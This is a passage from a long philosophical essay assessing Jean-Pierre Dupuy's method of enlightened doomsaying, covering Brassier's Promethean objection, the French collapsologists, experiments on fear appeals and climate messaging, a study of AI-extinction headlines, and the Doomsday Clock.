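He also warns that even a yearly risk of one in a thousand adds up. The cumulative risk is about 9.5 per cent over a century and passes 50 per cent after roughly 700 years. Dupuy reaches a similar conclusion by a worse argument when he writes that luck will one day tire of the coin always coming up heads. A fair coin is no more likely to come up tails after a long run of heads, but the chance of getting tails at least once rises with the number of tosses.

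War becomes practically certain in the long run only if the yearly risk does not keep falling. If the risk were 1 per cent this year and fell by a tenth every year, the total chance of a nuclear war would never reach 10 per cent. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, thinks the risk is now rising.

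## Brassier's objection: does the method depend on fixed human limits?

Almost everyone agrees that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe, but people disagree much more about technologies that might change human beings. Some might see a treatment that stopped ageing as a triumph, while others might think it destroyed something essential to human life. Dupuy discussed such technologies in a 2007 essay on the ethics of nanotechnology, which the philosopher Ray Brassier attacked in 2014. Brassier thinks Dupuy mistakes the present limits of human life for limits that people ought to respect. If Brassier is right, enlightened doomsaying may depend on the same mistake, because a prophet of doom has to decide which changes count as disasters.

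### Dupuy on remaking human beings

Dupuy was writing about the "NBIC convergence", the expected merging of nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules), biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. In *Les défis éthiques des nanotechnologies*, an earlier French version of the argument, Dupuy (2006) says that the convergence's backers want to take over from evolution, which has so far only tinkered, and design living things themselves. He gives the example of Israeli scientists who in 2003 made transistors by using DNA as a template to position carbon nanotubes. The scientists set off a process that put the tubes in place, rather than placing each one themselves. Dupuy had written with Grinbaum that engineers who work this way expect their creations to surprise them.

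Dupuy complains that most writing on the ethics of nanotechnology is really about prudence. He borrows an example from Kant, in which two shopkeepers charge honest prices, one out of duty and the other for fear of losing customers. A company that tests its nanoparticles only to avoid lawsuits is like the second shopkeeper. Dupuy adds that when governments think only about risk, the risk that worries them most is falling behind other countries, so critics of the technology have already lost the argument.

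Dupuy also repeats his objection to weighing costs against benefits when a technology may change what people value. A US presidential commission reported in 1982 that gene splicing might alter people's idea of what a person is, so it was uncertain what they would value. Dupuy objects to the word "uncertain" because it suggests that an answer already exists for research to find. He thinks future values are not yet settled, because the technologies people choose will help to form them.

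Suppose a government has to decide whether to allow a brain implant that makes people enjoy solitude. People would rate a solitary life at 3 out of 10 without the implant and at 8 with it. An analyst could predict both ratings perfectly and still not know which to use, because she lacks a standard for comparing the two lives. The problem is real, but it does not show that the future is indeterminate, since she would face it even if she knew exactly what was going to happen.

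Dupuy's own standard comes from Hannah Arendt, who distinguished human nature from the human condition. She doubted that human beings have a nature, or fixed essence, and thought that only a god could know it if they did. Their condition is the set of circumstances that shape their lives. Some of these are given, such as birth and death. People make others, such as cities and laws, which then shape those born among them. *Glancing back at Prometheus*, an essay on Brassier and his successors, quotes Dupuy's conclusion that people can shape what shapes them while respecting "the fragile equilibrium between the given and the made".

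Dupuy thinks the backers of the NBIC convergence are rebelling against everything given. His main example is the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who regards death at any age as a problem to overcome. Dupuy contrasts him with Ivan Illich, who said that people will never eliminate pain or cure every illness, and will certainly die. Traditional cultures helped people make sense of these facts. Dupuy fears that if people see their mortality only as a defect, they will lose "something infinitely precious", a phrase Gyrus also quotes in *On Ray Brassier and Prometheanism*. Dupuy finds a similar rebellion against birth in what Günther Anders called Promethean shame, the shame of having been born rather than manufactured.

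### Brassier's defence of Prometheanism

In Greek myth, Prometheus stole fire from the gods and gave it to humans. In *Prometheanism and its Critics* (2014; full Spanish translation in Avanessian and Reis, *Aceleracionismo*, 2017), Brassier uses "Prometheanism" to mean the ambition to remake the world and humanity by reason. He wants to recover Marx's project of reorganising society on a more rational basis. He thinks that much of the left has given this up and now hopes only for small, temporary pockets of justice. He does not defend the NBIC programme as it stands, and he describes its backers as right-wing Prometheans who believe that capitalism has won.

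*Glancing back at Prometheus* quotes Brassier's modest definition of Prometheanism as the claim that there is "no reason to assume a predetermined limit to what we can achieve". Under this definition, people can still discover real limits and have to work with them, as an engineer does after finding that a material melts at 600 degrees. Brassier objects to people who announce a limit before anyone has looked for it, or who treat a limit as good because it has lasted a long time.

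Brassier asks how anyone could know where the right balance between the given and the made lies, or when people have upset it. Illich's answer was to accept birth, suffering and death as permanent. Brassier replies that medicine has already reduced a great deal of suffering that people once thought unavoidable, and asks how much of the rest they should accept, and which kinds. History supports him. Until about 1800, nearly half of all children died before they grew up, and parents had good reason to regard this as part of the human condition. Someone who defended the balance at that time would have been defending a level of child mortality that turned out to be avoidable. Today about one child in 25 dies before the age of five.

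Dupuy could answer that he never opposed medicine, and that people can treat illness without hoping to abolish death. But he would need to say where treatment should stop. Few people would call it a rebellion against the given when an 80-year-old takes antibiotics for pneumonia. If a future drug repaired the damage that makes pneumonia so dangerous at 80, it is hard to see why taking it would be wrong. Illich's three statements would not help Dupuy answer, because all three would still be true if people took the drug.

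Brassier's best argument is that people do not need illness and death to have a meaningful life, though he grants that they have learned to find meaning in both. Similarly, soldiers often form deep friendships in war, but friendship does not depend on war. Dupuy fairly asks whether people would lose something precious by seeing death only as an enemy, but he does not show that they would.

In *Accelerationism, Prometheanism and Mythotechnesis*, O'Sullivan draws on Buddhism to suggest a correction to both men. He says that people are given impermanence and suffer because they want things to last. If so, they might reduce their suffering by changing what they want as well as by changing their bodies. No medicine can remove the cause of a widower's grief, for example, but he may learn to live with it. Illich might welcome this as part of the art of suffering. It also fits Brassier's definition,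 since people who stopped wanting permanence would have transformed themselves.

### The golem and the charge of theology

Brassier thinks Dupuy's balance is a religious idea. He discusses a medieval Jewish tale that Dupuy retells, in which the prophet Jeremiah learns the laws of creation well enough to make a golem, an artificial man. The golem immediately tells Jeremiah that he has brought confusion into the world and asks to be unmade. Jeremiah does so and concludes that people should seek the knowledge needed to make a man but should not use it.

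Brassier notes that Dupuy does not condemn making life as a theft from God. In the tradition behind the tale, people imitate God when they create. But Brassier complains that Dupuy never explains why upsetting the balance is harmful. He suspects Dupuy of assuming that somebody arranged the world and that people ought to leave the arrangement alone. In Brassier's view, nobody made the world, and it has no purpose. It already contained imbalance, so the imbalance humans add is no more or less objectionable.

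This is a little unfair to the golem, who does give a reason. From now on, he says, nobody who meets a man in the street will know whether God made him or Jeremiah did. People can worry about this without believing in God. A perfect forgery of a €50 note does no harm to the person who spends it, but people who know such notes are in circulation trust all €50 notes less. The tale suggests that the harm lies in being unable to tell golems from other people, but it does not explain what people would lose.

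A balance can also be worth protecting for ordinary reasons. People limit fertiliser to keep a lake from turning murky because they want to swim in it, not because they think God decided how clear it should be. Dupuy could defend a balance in human life in the same way if he could show what would happen when people upset it, but in the 2007 essay he mostly relies on the word "fragile".

Brassier also has to explain how people could choose well without such a balance. According to Dupuy, as scientists learn to treat the mind as a machine, people gain more power over it but have less reason to trust the mind that uses the power, since it is a machine too. In a passage O'Sullivan quotes, Brassier answers that reasoning means following rules, which can arise from physical patterns and which people revise over time. On this view a person can be a mechanism and still reason well, much as a silicon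 calculator can add correctly. But a calculator's owner still has to decide what to calculate, so the comparison doesn't explain how people would choose what to do with their power. Gyrus thinks Brassier has little to offer on this problem beyond accusing those who worry about it of sentimentality.

Brassier also says little about disaster. In a 2013 talk in New York that preceded the essay, he said that catastrophes caused by technology are "not an objection to the desire to be able to foresee and control". Gyrus finds the argument for this weak, but Dupuy could accept the claim itself. He follows Jonas in thinking that people have a duty to foresee what their technologies will do, and a prophet of doom wants to control what happens. Dupuy and Brassier disagree about whether people should ever give up a particular technology. Brassier's remark does not settle that, because people can reasonably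 want to understand a technology while others reasonably want to restrict its use.

### Indeterminacy and Heidegger

Dupuy accuses other writers of mistaking an indeterminate future for a merely unknown one. Brassier traces this charge to the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who taught Arendt, Anders and Jonas. Heidegger held that human beings, unlike all other things, have no fixed essence and are always living towards a future. On Brassier's reading, Dupuy thinks the results of human creativity are indeterminate because humans exist in this open way. It would follow that no science could fully describe human beings as objects, and that engineers who hope to redesign them have misunderstood what they are.

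Brassier wants to keep open the possibility that science can explain human beings completely, but he does not show that their future is determinate. He explains where he thinks Dupuy's idea came from, but an idea with a doubtful origin can still be true. Dupuy's stated reason is simpler than the one Brassier attributes to him. Dupuy says that nobody can predict future values because the choices people make now will help produce them, and a reader can accept this without having an opinion about Heidegger.

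### Which parts of the method need fixed limits

Brassier criticizes the 2007 essay rather than enlightened doomsaying. In the translation that Avanessian and Reis published, Dupuy's 2002 book on doomsaying appears only in a footnote listing some of his works. Brassier does not discuss projected time, ε or the paradox of the successful warning, so anyone using his objection against the method has to work out where it applies.

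Brassier's objection does not apply to the logic of prophecy. If engineers gave everyone in a town a lifespan of 300 years and a perfect memory, the townspeople would still react to a warning that their dam was going to burst, and a forecaster would still have to allow for their reaction. The tiny weight that Dupuy leaves to the catastrophe, ε, does not depend on a doctrine of human nature either. Dupuy calls the future indeterminate in his 2007 essay because people's values are not yet settled, and in his theory of projected time because the disaster is both present and absent. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other.

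Brassier's objection applies to part of the case against precaution. Dupuy calls the uncertainty about new technologies objective partly because human powers of calculation will always be limited. Brassier could reply that nobody knows how far those powers will grow. Since the 1980s, weather forecasters have extended the range of a useful forecast by about a day every ten years. They still cannot predict whether it will rain on a particular day next year, because small disturbances in the atmosphere grow so fast that even a much cleverer forecaster would fail. Dupuy's argument is safer when he bases it on how such systems behave than on the limits of the people studying them.

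The method also assumes a psychological limit. Dupuy thinks people need a prophet because they cannot believe what they know, and he agrees with Anders that they can no longer picture what they can make. People will always need something like doomsaying if these weaknesses are permanent, but it would be a temporary aid if education or better pictures could cure them. Dupuy does not have to decide which is true, because the method could work in either case.

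Doomsaying is itself a rather Promethean idea. Brassier opens his essay by asking whether people should try to "do something with time, or even to time". Dupuy proposes doing so, because he wants people to replace their ordinary sense of an open future with projected time. If people should respect what is given in human life, he needs to explain why they may alter their sense of time but not their lifespan. He could reasonably answer that a change in their sense of time is easy to undo, but that would make reversibility the test, and some changes to the body can be undone too.

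### Choosing the catastrophe

Someone has to decide what counts as a catastrophe before a prophet can announce one, and Dupuy's view of human limits can make a large difference to that decision. It makes no difference for a burst dam or a nuclear war, which Brassier has as much reason to fear as Dupuy does. But if a laboratory were close to stopping human ageing, a follower of Illich might announce the end of mortal life as a disaster and ask people to look back on it in mourning. A follower of Brassier might use the same method to announce that the research had failed and that billions of people had died of old age. The method works equally well for both announcements, so it does not help anyone choose between them.

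Dupuy also refuses to weigh the worst catastrophes against benefits. Suppose a medical technology would prevent a million deaths a year but had a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all eight billion people alive. The expected loss is 8,000 deaths a year, so an analyst who counted only people alive today would approve the technology. Jonas's rule against gambling with the existence of humankind would forbid it. A Promethean could accept this rule without a doctrine of fixed limits, because people can go on transforming themselves only if some of them survive.

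In his earlier book *Nihil Unbound* (2007), as Gyrus describes it, Brassier argues from the eventual end of the universe that the philosopher must recognise that he or she is "already dead". Anders's Noah tells the crowd almost the same thing, but he says it so that a carpenter will help him build an ark, while Brassier is talking about an end that nobody can prevent. A person can believe that everything will end in many billions of years and still want to avoid a nuclear war soon.

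The refusal to weigh benefits is much harder to defend without Dupuy's view of human limits when the feared loss is a changed way of life rather than extinction. Parents who could protect their child from dementia would want to know what the treatment does and what its drawbacks are. If someone told them that it upset the balance between the given and the made, they could fairly ask how much that mattered compared with dementia. Brassier would have to weigh benefits too. He says that progress is often savage and that some savageries are better than others, and ranking them requires comparing what each one achieves with the harm it does.

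### What Dupuy can reply

Dupuy rejects the idea of a fixed human nature outright in the 2007 essay, which gives him a good answer to anyone who says he believes in one. He agrees with Arendt that people would be no less human if the conditions of their lives were different. He also says that science and religion have together removed any limit guaranteed by nature or by the sacred. Brassier knows that Dupuy distinguishes the human condition from human nature, but he gives little attention to the claim about limits, which makes the charge of hidden theology less convincing.

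But this reply limits the objections Dupuy can make. If people would remain human under different conditions, he cannot object that a technology would make them something else. He has to show that life under the new conditions would be worse, which again raises the question of how to compare it with life under the present ones.

Dupuy answers that a free society has to set limits for itself, since nobody else will. He bases this on Rousseau and Kant, who defined freedom as obedience to a law one gives oneself. In the French version, he adds that rules emerge from the problems they are meant to regulate, which is close to what Brassier says about rules that people revise over time. A town that bans building on a flood plain has set itself such a limit, and it can lift the ban if engineers find a way to keep the land dry. Limits that people choose and can change are not fixed, so if Dupuy relies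 on this answer, he can keep the method and give up Illich's list of permanent facts.

Brassier does not defeat Dupuy's further argument that some technologies could change the people who are supposed to judge them. Suppose a government put a drug in the water that made everyone content with whatever happened to them. A year later, every citizen would approve of the decision, but their approval would not be evidence that it was a good one, because the drug had produced it. Brassier's rules do not prevent this, since people who revised their rules after taking the drug would be content with the result. People therefore have a reason to be careful before using such technologies, and it does not depend on God or a natural balance.

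### Larrère's different criticism

Catherine Larrère, who also criticises the theorists of collapse, thinks the project of enhancing human beings is more Pelagian than Promethean. Pelagius, a Christian teacher active in Rome around 400, held that people could live without sin by their own efforts. Augustine replied that this required God's grace, and the Church condemned Pelagius's teaching.

Calling a project Pelagian instead of Promethean changes the accusation. Prometheus took something that belonged to the gods, so people who call a project Promethean usually mean that it crosses a forbidden line. Pelagius merely thought that people could perfect themselves without help. This description suits some of Dupuy's own examples better than the myth does. People who feel Anders's shame at having been born dislike owing their existence to someone else, but they don't want to steal anything.

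The Pelagian charge also avoids Brassier's main question, because a critic can make it without saying where the balance between the given and the made lies. Grace is a religious idea, but the point has a secular version. Nobody chooses their parents or first language, and a person who pays for an enhancement depends on the researchers who developed it and the nurses who look after her. Brassier is less open to this charge than Kurzweil, because he wants people to transform the world together and has no interest in the self-made individual.

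Larrère's criticism is of little use to a prophet of doom, however. Someone may be wrong to think she owes nothing to anybody, but that mistake is not a catastrophe. Before asking people to mourn the results of enhancement in advance, the prophet would still have to say what disaster he expected it to cause.

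## Whether announcing catastrophe moves people to act

After choosing a disaster to warn about, a prophet still has to announce it in a way that makes people act. Dupuy thinks the best-known French prophets of doom fail at this. They call themselves *collapsologues*, with "a hint of irony" according to The New York Review of Books. Their leading figure, Pablo Servigne, wrote a 2015 bestseller on collapse with Raphaël Stevens. Gillouard (2020), in *L'éthique en temps de catastrophe*, quotes their definition of collapse as a process that ends with most people unable to get basic necessities, such as water, food and housing, at a reasonable cost from services regulated by law.

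Yves Cochet called collapse possible from 2020, probable in 2025 and certain by about 2030, but 2025 passed without a collapse.

### Dupuy's quarrel with the collapsologists

Dupuy thinks the collapsologists' cause is just and agrees that nobody can rule out a collapse. But he says they underestimate their influence on the public and discourage people from acting as surely as the optimists who trust that humanity always pulls through. If the catastrophe comes, it will seem to prove the collapsologists right and the optimists wrong, so the collapsologists are less likely to notice the harm they did.

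Dupuy accuses the collapsologists of making people give up, and he supports this with Jaspers's warning against being certain of either war or peace. The comparison is imperfect because a forecast of war does harm by making people act. A government that is sure of war buys weapons, and its neighbour does the same. Dupuy also offers no data on whether the collapsologists' readers do give up.

Other French critics share his worry. Six researchers, including the climatologist Jean Jouzel, wrote in Le Monde that a collapse was possible but not certain, and that several partial collapses were more likely than a single general one. An article in the French review Sesame (2021) argues that the collapsologists' analyses are performative, because people base their own plans and political strategies on them.

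Servigne and Stevens answered the charge of fatalism by writing that collapse is certain and for that reason not tragic, since people who accept it can try to avoid its worst consequences. People who are certain of a collapse can redirect their efforts without giving up, just as townspeople can move their furniture upstairs before a flood they cannot stop.

Gillouard thinks certainty misdirects those efforts. If readers believe the real catastrophe is always about to arrive, they see today's droughts and extinctions mainly as signs of it. They then prepare themselves, their families and small self-sufficient communities, and do little for people who are already suffering and cannot prepare. Some may look forward to the collapse because they expect it to sweep away an unjust society and let the survivors start again as equals.

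Gillouard also gives a counterexample to the view that certainty makes people passive. In 1934 the French philosopher Simone Weil predicted that the "social machine" of modern civilisation would break down, perhaps in decades or centuries. She expected oppression to get worse before then and doubted that political action could stop it, but she kept working against oppression until she died. Weil was unusual, and she already had strong moral commitments. Gillouard concludes that the prospect of catastrophe moves only people who accept a duty to protect those it threatens. If that is right, a prophet cannot make people accept that duty by describing the disaster more vividly.

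Declerck and Macraigne (2025), in *Collapse, a Simple Question of Time*, argue that the quarrel between Dupuy and the collapsologists Servigne and Stevens is largely unfounded. They find misunderstanding both in how Servigne and Stevens use Dupuy's ideas and in why he rejects theirs. The two sides' writings give this some support. Servigne and Stevens call collapse certain but its worst effects avoidable, and Dupuy calls the catastrophe necessary but says people can keep putting it off. Both want people to accept a disaster as settled so that they will work on what they can still change. Their practical aims still differ, since Dupuy hopes to prevent the disaster and the collapsologists mostly hope to soften it.

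As an alternative, Declerck and Macraigne turn to Gaston Berger, the founder of *prospective*, who distinguished events from situations. For example, a dam bursting is an event, while a town sitting below a dam that nobody maintains is a situation. The townspeople can start changing the situation today without first agreeing on whether the flood is certain, necessary or likely.

The distinction also bears on a weakness that Gillouard finds in Dupuy's method. Dupuy asks people to watch for the accident that would set off the catastrophe. This suits nuclear war, which one mistake could start, but climate change comes from billions of ordinary acts, such as driving to work and heating a house, so there is no single accident to postpone. Dupuy himself has moved towards a slower picture of disaster. In *Ce ne sera pas un bang, mais un long gémissement* (2022), he writes that people should perhaps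 fear one great catastrophe less than a long downward spiral in which they adapt to climate change by getting used to misery and oppression. It is hard to see how anyone could mourn something in advance, as Anders's Noah did, when it only gets slightly worse each year.

### Whether the prophet can explain himself

Dupuy's lone prophet relies on a ruse, since he succeeds best when his listeners do not know that he has taken their reactions into account. Dupuy adds that nobody will suspect the prophet if the prophecy comes true and the outcome is good.

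Many people would object to this even if it saved lives. In 1795 Kant proposed that a plan affecting other people's rights is unjust if it would fail once they knew about it. The French economist Serge Latouche, whom Gillouard quotes, calls enlightened doomsaying "a method of governance" for making people prudent about major technological risks. A government that uses this method is managing its citizens' reactions, and they might reasonably prefer to be told the facts.

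Some forecasts pass Kant's test easily. If a newspaper prints the calculations behind the engineer's accurate forecast of a 40 per cent chance of flooding, the townspeople will learn that she told them the truth and will have no reason to change their plans. But if she had said the flood was certain because she thought the true figure would not frighten them enough, publishing the calculations would make her warning ineffective, and probably her next one too.

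Dupuy's prophecy of doom falls between these cases. He wants the disaster to keep a tiny weight in the announced future. If that weight matches the danger that remains after people react, the prophet can publish his reasoning, but his prophecy then looks like an ordinary forecast of a small risk. If the prophet calls the disaster fate because a small risk would leave people unmoved, he has to hide that reason from them.

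Dupuy's answer is the kind of convention he sees in French planning, where a group knowingly acts as its own prophet. He calls this version much more democratic and says that predicting the future and choosing it as a goal are then the same. It passes Kant's test because nobody is keeping a secret.

But Dupuy says the prophet is the group "or, in any case, its representatives". Most French people took no part in agreeing on the plan's image of the future. For them, it was still a forecast that somebody else had chosen for its effect. A group can also change its mind. If a town council votes to treat a flood as fixed, the next council can vote to stop, and people who know this will find it hard to think of the flood as fate.

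A convention is also hard to keep if someone can gain by breaking it while others keep it. A factory that keeps polluting a river while its competitors pay for filters makes more money than they do, even if its owners sincerely share the town's picture of a future in which the river is dead. The town would need inspectors and fines to enforce the agreement, and it could use these without adopting any convention about the future.

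### Foessel and the democratic objection

The French philosopher Michaël Foessel criticizes apocalyptic thinking more broadly in *Après la fin du monde* (2012). According to Lourme (2013), in *L'apocalypse qui vient*, Foessel objects to what happens to politics when people treat the end as certain, though he does not dismiss the dangers or think it irrational to fear them. People then value the present only as the time left before the end, and experts who claim to know the future tell everyone else what they must do. These experts offer a choice between survival and extinction, which is not really a choice. Foessel wants to defend the independence of the present because a democratic decision requires citizens who could have decided otherwise.

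Lourme's review does not mention Dupuy, but the objection applies to anyone who asks people to regard the future as fixed. Dupuy could answer that the danger limits people's choices, whatever view of time they hold. A town cannot vote for a cracking dam to be sound, but it can still choose whether to repair the dam, drain the reservoir or move the houses, and whether to pay by taxing landowners or by cutting the school budget. A prophet who says that the dam will burst has not settled any of these questions. Foessel's criticism is strongest when a prophet goes straight from the danger to a single policy and says there is no time to discuss it.

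Foessel also distinguishes life from a world, by which he means relationships and surroundings that make sense to people and give them a part to play. He thinks apocalyptic politics aims only to keep people alive. The people of a town might survive every flood by moving into barracks on a hill, but lose most of what they valued about living there. Dupuy is closer to Foessel here than one might expect. In his 2022 article, he describes people adapting to misery and asks whether that is what they want. The question would make no sense if he cared only about survival.

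Gillouard makes a different political complaint, that Dupuy and Jonas write as if everyone were in the same position, which hides the fact that some people profit from the damage. He contrasts them with Pierre-Henri Castel, a philosopher and psychoanalyst, who in 2018 asked readers to assume that humanity will certainly die out within a few centuries. Castel imagines that the rich and powerful already know this and have decided to enjoy themselves while they can. The story may make readers angry enough to resist, but Gillouard observes that readers who are certain of extinction may also give up or try to grab what comfort they can for themselves.

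Anger has risks of its own. Le Cardinal (2009), in *A la recherche de modèles formels de la genèse*, sees a resemblance between Dupuy's method and René Girard's theory of the scapegoat, in which a divided crowd makes peace by turning on one victim. Dupuy hopes to unite people through a shared fear instead. Le Cardinal would rather first motivate people with something that attracts them, then reassure them by managing the risks they fear, and warn them against looking for someone to blame. This claim is as much psychological as political, and psychologists have spent decades testing whether frightening people works.

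### What experiments on fear have found

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by frightening them. Psychologists and public bodies disagree about whether fear appeals work. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance thinks they do not work. Critics say that frightened people become defensive and may avoid the message or find fault with it.

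*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. Each study compared people who saw a fear appeal with people who saw a less frightening message or none, and measured how closely their attitudes, intentions or behaviour matched the advice. The average effect was *d* = 0.29 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35), where *d* is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. An effect of this size means that the average person who saw the more frightening message scored higher than about 61 per cent of the comparison group.

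This is a modest effect, and the messages were much better at frightening people than at persuading them. In the 71 samples where researchers measured fear, the effect on fear was *d* = 1.00. Across 21 comparisons, very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones (*d* = −0.05). The interval runs from −0.34 to 0.24, so the studies cannot rule out a useful gain or a similar loss, but they don't support a prophet's expectation that making the disaster more terrible will move people more.

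Fear appeals worked better if they included an efficacy statement, which tells people that they can do what the message recommends or that doing it will protect them. In Wong and Cappella's study of smokers, which is part of the data, a frightening message had no effect on intentions without strong efficacy information (*d* = −0.01) and a large effect with it (*d* = 0.81). But single studies can mislead. When Wurtele and Maddux tried to persuade women to exercise, the frightening message worked best without an efficacy statement, though each comparison included only about 40 women.

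Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals without efficacy statements still helped a little on average, and that no kind of fear appeal reliably backfired. This counts against the common claim that frightening people without offering a way out makes matters worse. Frightening messages may still backfire in some cases, because the results varied a great deal and the effect was negative in several individual samples.

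The role of efficacy fits David Fleming's principle that people recognise a risk only as far as they think solutions exist. It also fits a successful warning that the Larrères describe in their interview with André. French foresters warned that bare mountains would turn the country into a desert. The Larrères regard this as rhetoric meant to frighten people, but parliament passed laws to replant the mountains. The remedy was obvious, and the foresters were the people who knew how to plant the trees.

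Fear appeals are harder to use for the catastrophes Dupuy writes about. A smoker can throw away her cigarettes, but a citizen who fears nuclear war cannot dismantle a missile, and it would be dishonest to tell her that she can. Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that fear appeals work better for things people do once, such as getting a vaccination, than for things they have to keep doing, such as exercising. The permanent vigilance Dupuy wants is behaviour of the second kind.

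Dolores Albarracín, the study's senior author, advises against relying on fear alone. She says in Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015) that teaching people the skills they need to change their behaviour will probably work better in most situations. She also points out that the studies compared more frightening messages with less frightening ones, rather than frightened people with calm ones.

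Researchers have measured people's attitudes and intentions more often than their behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour. In that study, people who saw a flipchart with a frightening message about tetanus were no more likely to get vaccinated than people who saw the same information without the frightening message.

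### Gloomy messages about the climate

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest relevant experiment. The researchers randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 short messages or exercises, or to a control group that read a passage of literature. One message presented facts about the effects of climate change in the "doom and gloom" style of much news coverage.

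The researchers then measured what people believed, which policies they supported and whether they would share on social media a fact about food and carbon emissions. Finally, participants could do up to eight pages of a dull task, picking out certain numbers. For every page someone finished, the researchers paid for a real tree.

| What the researchers measured | What worked best | Gain over the control group |
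|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0 to 100) | Making climate change feel closer | 2.3 points |
| Support for climate policy (0 to 100) | Writing a letter to a member of a future generation | 2.6 points |
| Willingness to share information | The gloomy message | 12.1 per cent |
| Trees planted | Nothing | None |

The gloomy message increased sharing the most, but the people who read it appeared to plant fewer trees than the control group. If the researchers had measured only sharing, they would have called the message a success. A prophet who judges his warning by how widely it spreads could easily make the same mistake.

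The exercises that appeared to reduce tree planting also took the longest, so some of the reduction may have occurred because participants ran out of time or patience. When the researchers adjusted for this, some of the negative effects remained, and five other exercises, not including the gloomy message, now seemed to increase planting.

One exercise was close to Dupuy's method, though it did not ask participants to treat the future they imagined as fixed. They imagined themselves in the future and wrote a letter to their present selves, describing what they would have wanted to do about climate change. The exercise strengthened belief even among people who were sceptical at the start, but like all the others, it did not lead to more trees being planted than the control passage did.

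Before participants received any message, their average belief in climate change was already about 86 out of 100. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* reports that about 72 per cent of Americans and 85 per cent of people worldwide believe that climate change is happening, although many of them do nothing about it. This seems to count against Dupuy's claim that people fail to act because they do not believe. He would answer that a survey response shows what people know rather than what they believe. But he then needs a way to identify belief that doesn't depend on whether people act. Otherwise he would count every case of inaction as disbelief, and no evidence could show him wrong.

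### Messages about extinction from AI

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested messages about a catastrophe that has not begun. Some critics say that warnings about human extinction from AI distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants saw headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, while others saw headlines about its present harms or possible benefits.

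The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms. In every group, people worried more about present harms than about extinction. People seem able to take in a warning about the worst case without losing interest in smaller dangers, which answers a practical objection to doomsaying. However, Hoes and Gilardi measured concern just after people had read a few headlines. They did not test whether anyone wrote to a politician or changed how they voted, and the vaccination and climate studies give good reason not to assume that people would.

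### What nobody has tested

None of these experiments tests enlightened doomsaying. Tannenbaum and colleagues define a fear appeal as a message about the harm that will come to people *if* they do not follow its advice. Fear appeals are thus conditional warnings, which Dupuy thinks are too weak to move people, though on average they do move people a little. The climate and AI messages described serious dangers, but did not present a catastrophe as both necessary and still avoidable.

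One message that Tannenbaum and colleagues describe told women that one in fourteen of them was "destined" to develop breast cancer. To make a more personal version, its designers added that every woman might get the disease, including the reader. They made the threat feel closer by calling it possible, which Dupuy considers weaker than calling it destined.

Researchers could test Dupuy's method fairly cheaply. In a flood-prone town, they could tell one group of people that the dam will probably burst unless the town repairs it, a second group that it will certainly burst, and a third that the flood is already part of the town's future but that people can keep putting it off. A month later, they could count how many people in each group had come to a public meeting or given money for repairs. They could also tell half of each group why the forecaster chose those words, to see whether the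 method still works when people know the reason for the wording.

They would also need to ask what people thought the third warning meant. If most thought the flood was likely but preventable, they would have read it as an ordinary warning, and any effect would be due to its tone. If most thought nothing could help, the method would have produced the fatalism that Dupuy criticises in the collapsologists. He needs a good number of people to understand the warning in neither way.

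### The Doomsday Clock

Experiments last minutes or weeks, but Dupuy wants people to keep a catastrophe in view permanently. The nearest thing to such a lasting warning is the Doomsday Clock of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine that Manhattan Project scientists helped start in 1945. Midnight on the Clock stands for the end of civilisation. The artist Martyl Langsdorf drew it for the June 1947 cover and set it at seven minutes to midnight, mainly because that position looked right.

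The magazine's experts now review the setting every year. Since 2007 they have considered climate change as well as nuclear weapons, and they have also considered biological threats and AI. The Clock stood at two minutes to midnight in 1953, after the United States and the Soviet Union tested thermonuclear weapons, and at 17 minutes in 1991, after the two countries signed a treaty to cut their long-range arsenals. In January 2026 the Bulletin moved it from 89 seconds to 85, the closest to midnight it has ever been.

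In *L'Horloge de la fin du monde*, Defilippi (2021) calls the Doomsday Clock a successful example of enlightened doomsaying. He argues that it makes an abstract danger easier to feel, uses fear to support reason, and encourages people to look at the present from the point of view of the end. Eugene Rabinowitch, who co-founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, said he wanted to "frighten men into rationality".

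The Doomsday Clock does resemble Dupuy's method, but its hands can move backwards, as they have several times, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has used the slogan "Turn Back the Clock". The Clock therefore represents a future that people can bring nearer or push away, which is much closer to ordinary branching time than to Dupuy's loop. It also contains a simple efficacy message, that action can reduce the danger, though this is mainly for governments, since ordinary readers cannot sign arms treaties.

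Defilippi bases his verdict on how the Clock works as a symbol and on how many people have copied it. In September 2020, for example, artists made a large public clock in Manhattan count down the time left before global warming became irreversible, starting at a little over seven years. He leaves the Clock's cultural and media impact for others to study, and he gives no evidence that it has changed any government's policy.

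Such evidence would be hard to get, because the experts move the hands in response to events. They moved the Clock back in 1991 because of the treaty, so the treaty is not a sign that the Clock worked. The Clock did not move during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, because the crisis was over before the Bulletin could react, so it gave no warning of the most dangerous days of the Cold War. It had stood at seven minutes to midnight since 1960, and the experts next moved it in 1963, back to twelve minutes, after the treaty limiting nuclear tests.

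People may also get used to the warnings. The Bulletin moved the Doomsday Clock four seconds closer to midnight in 2026, which on an ordinary clock face would move the minute hand by less than half a degree. In 2019, after more than seventy years of publishing the Clock, the Bulletin described a "new abnormal", an extremely dangerous state of affairs that governments were not responding to adequately. Governments might have done even less without the Clock, but there is no way to test this.

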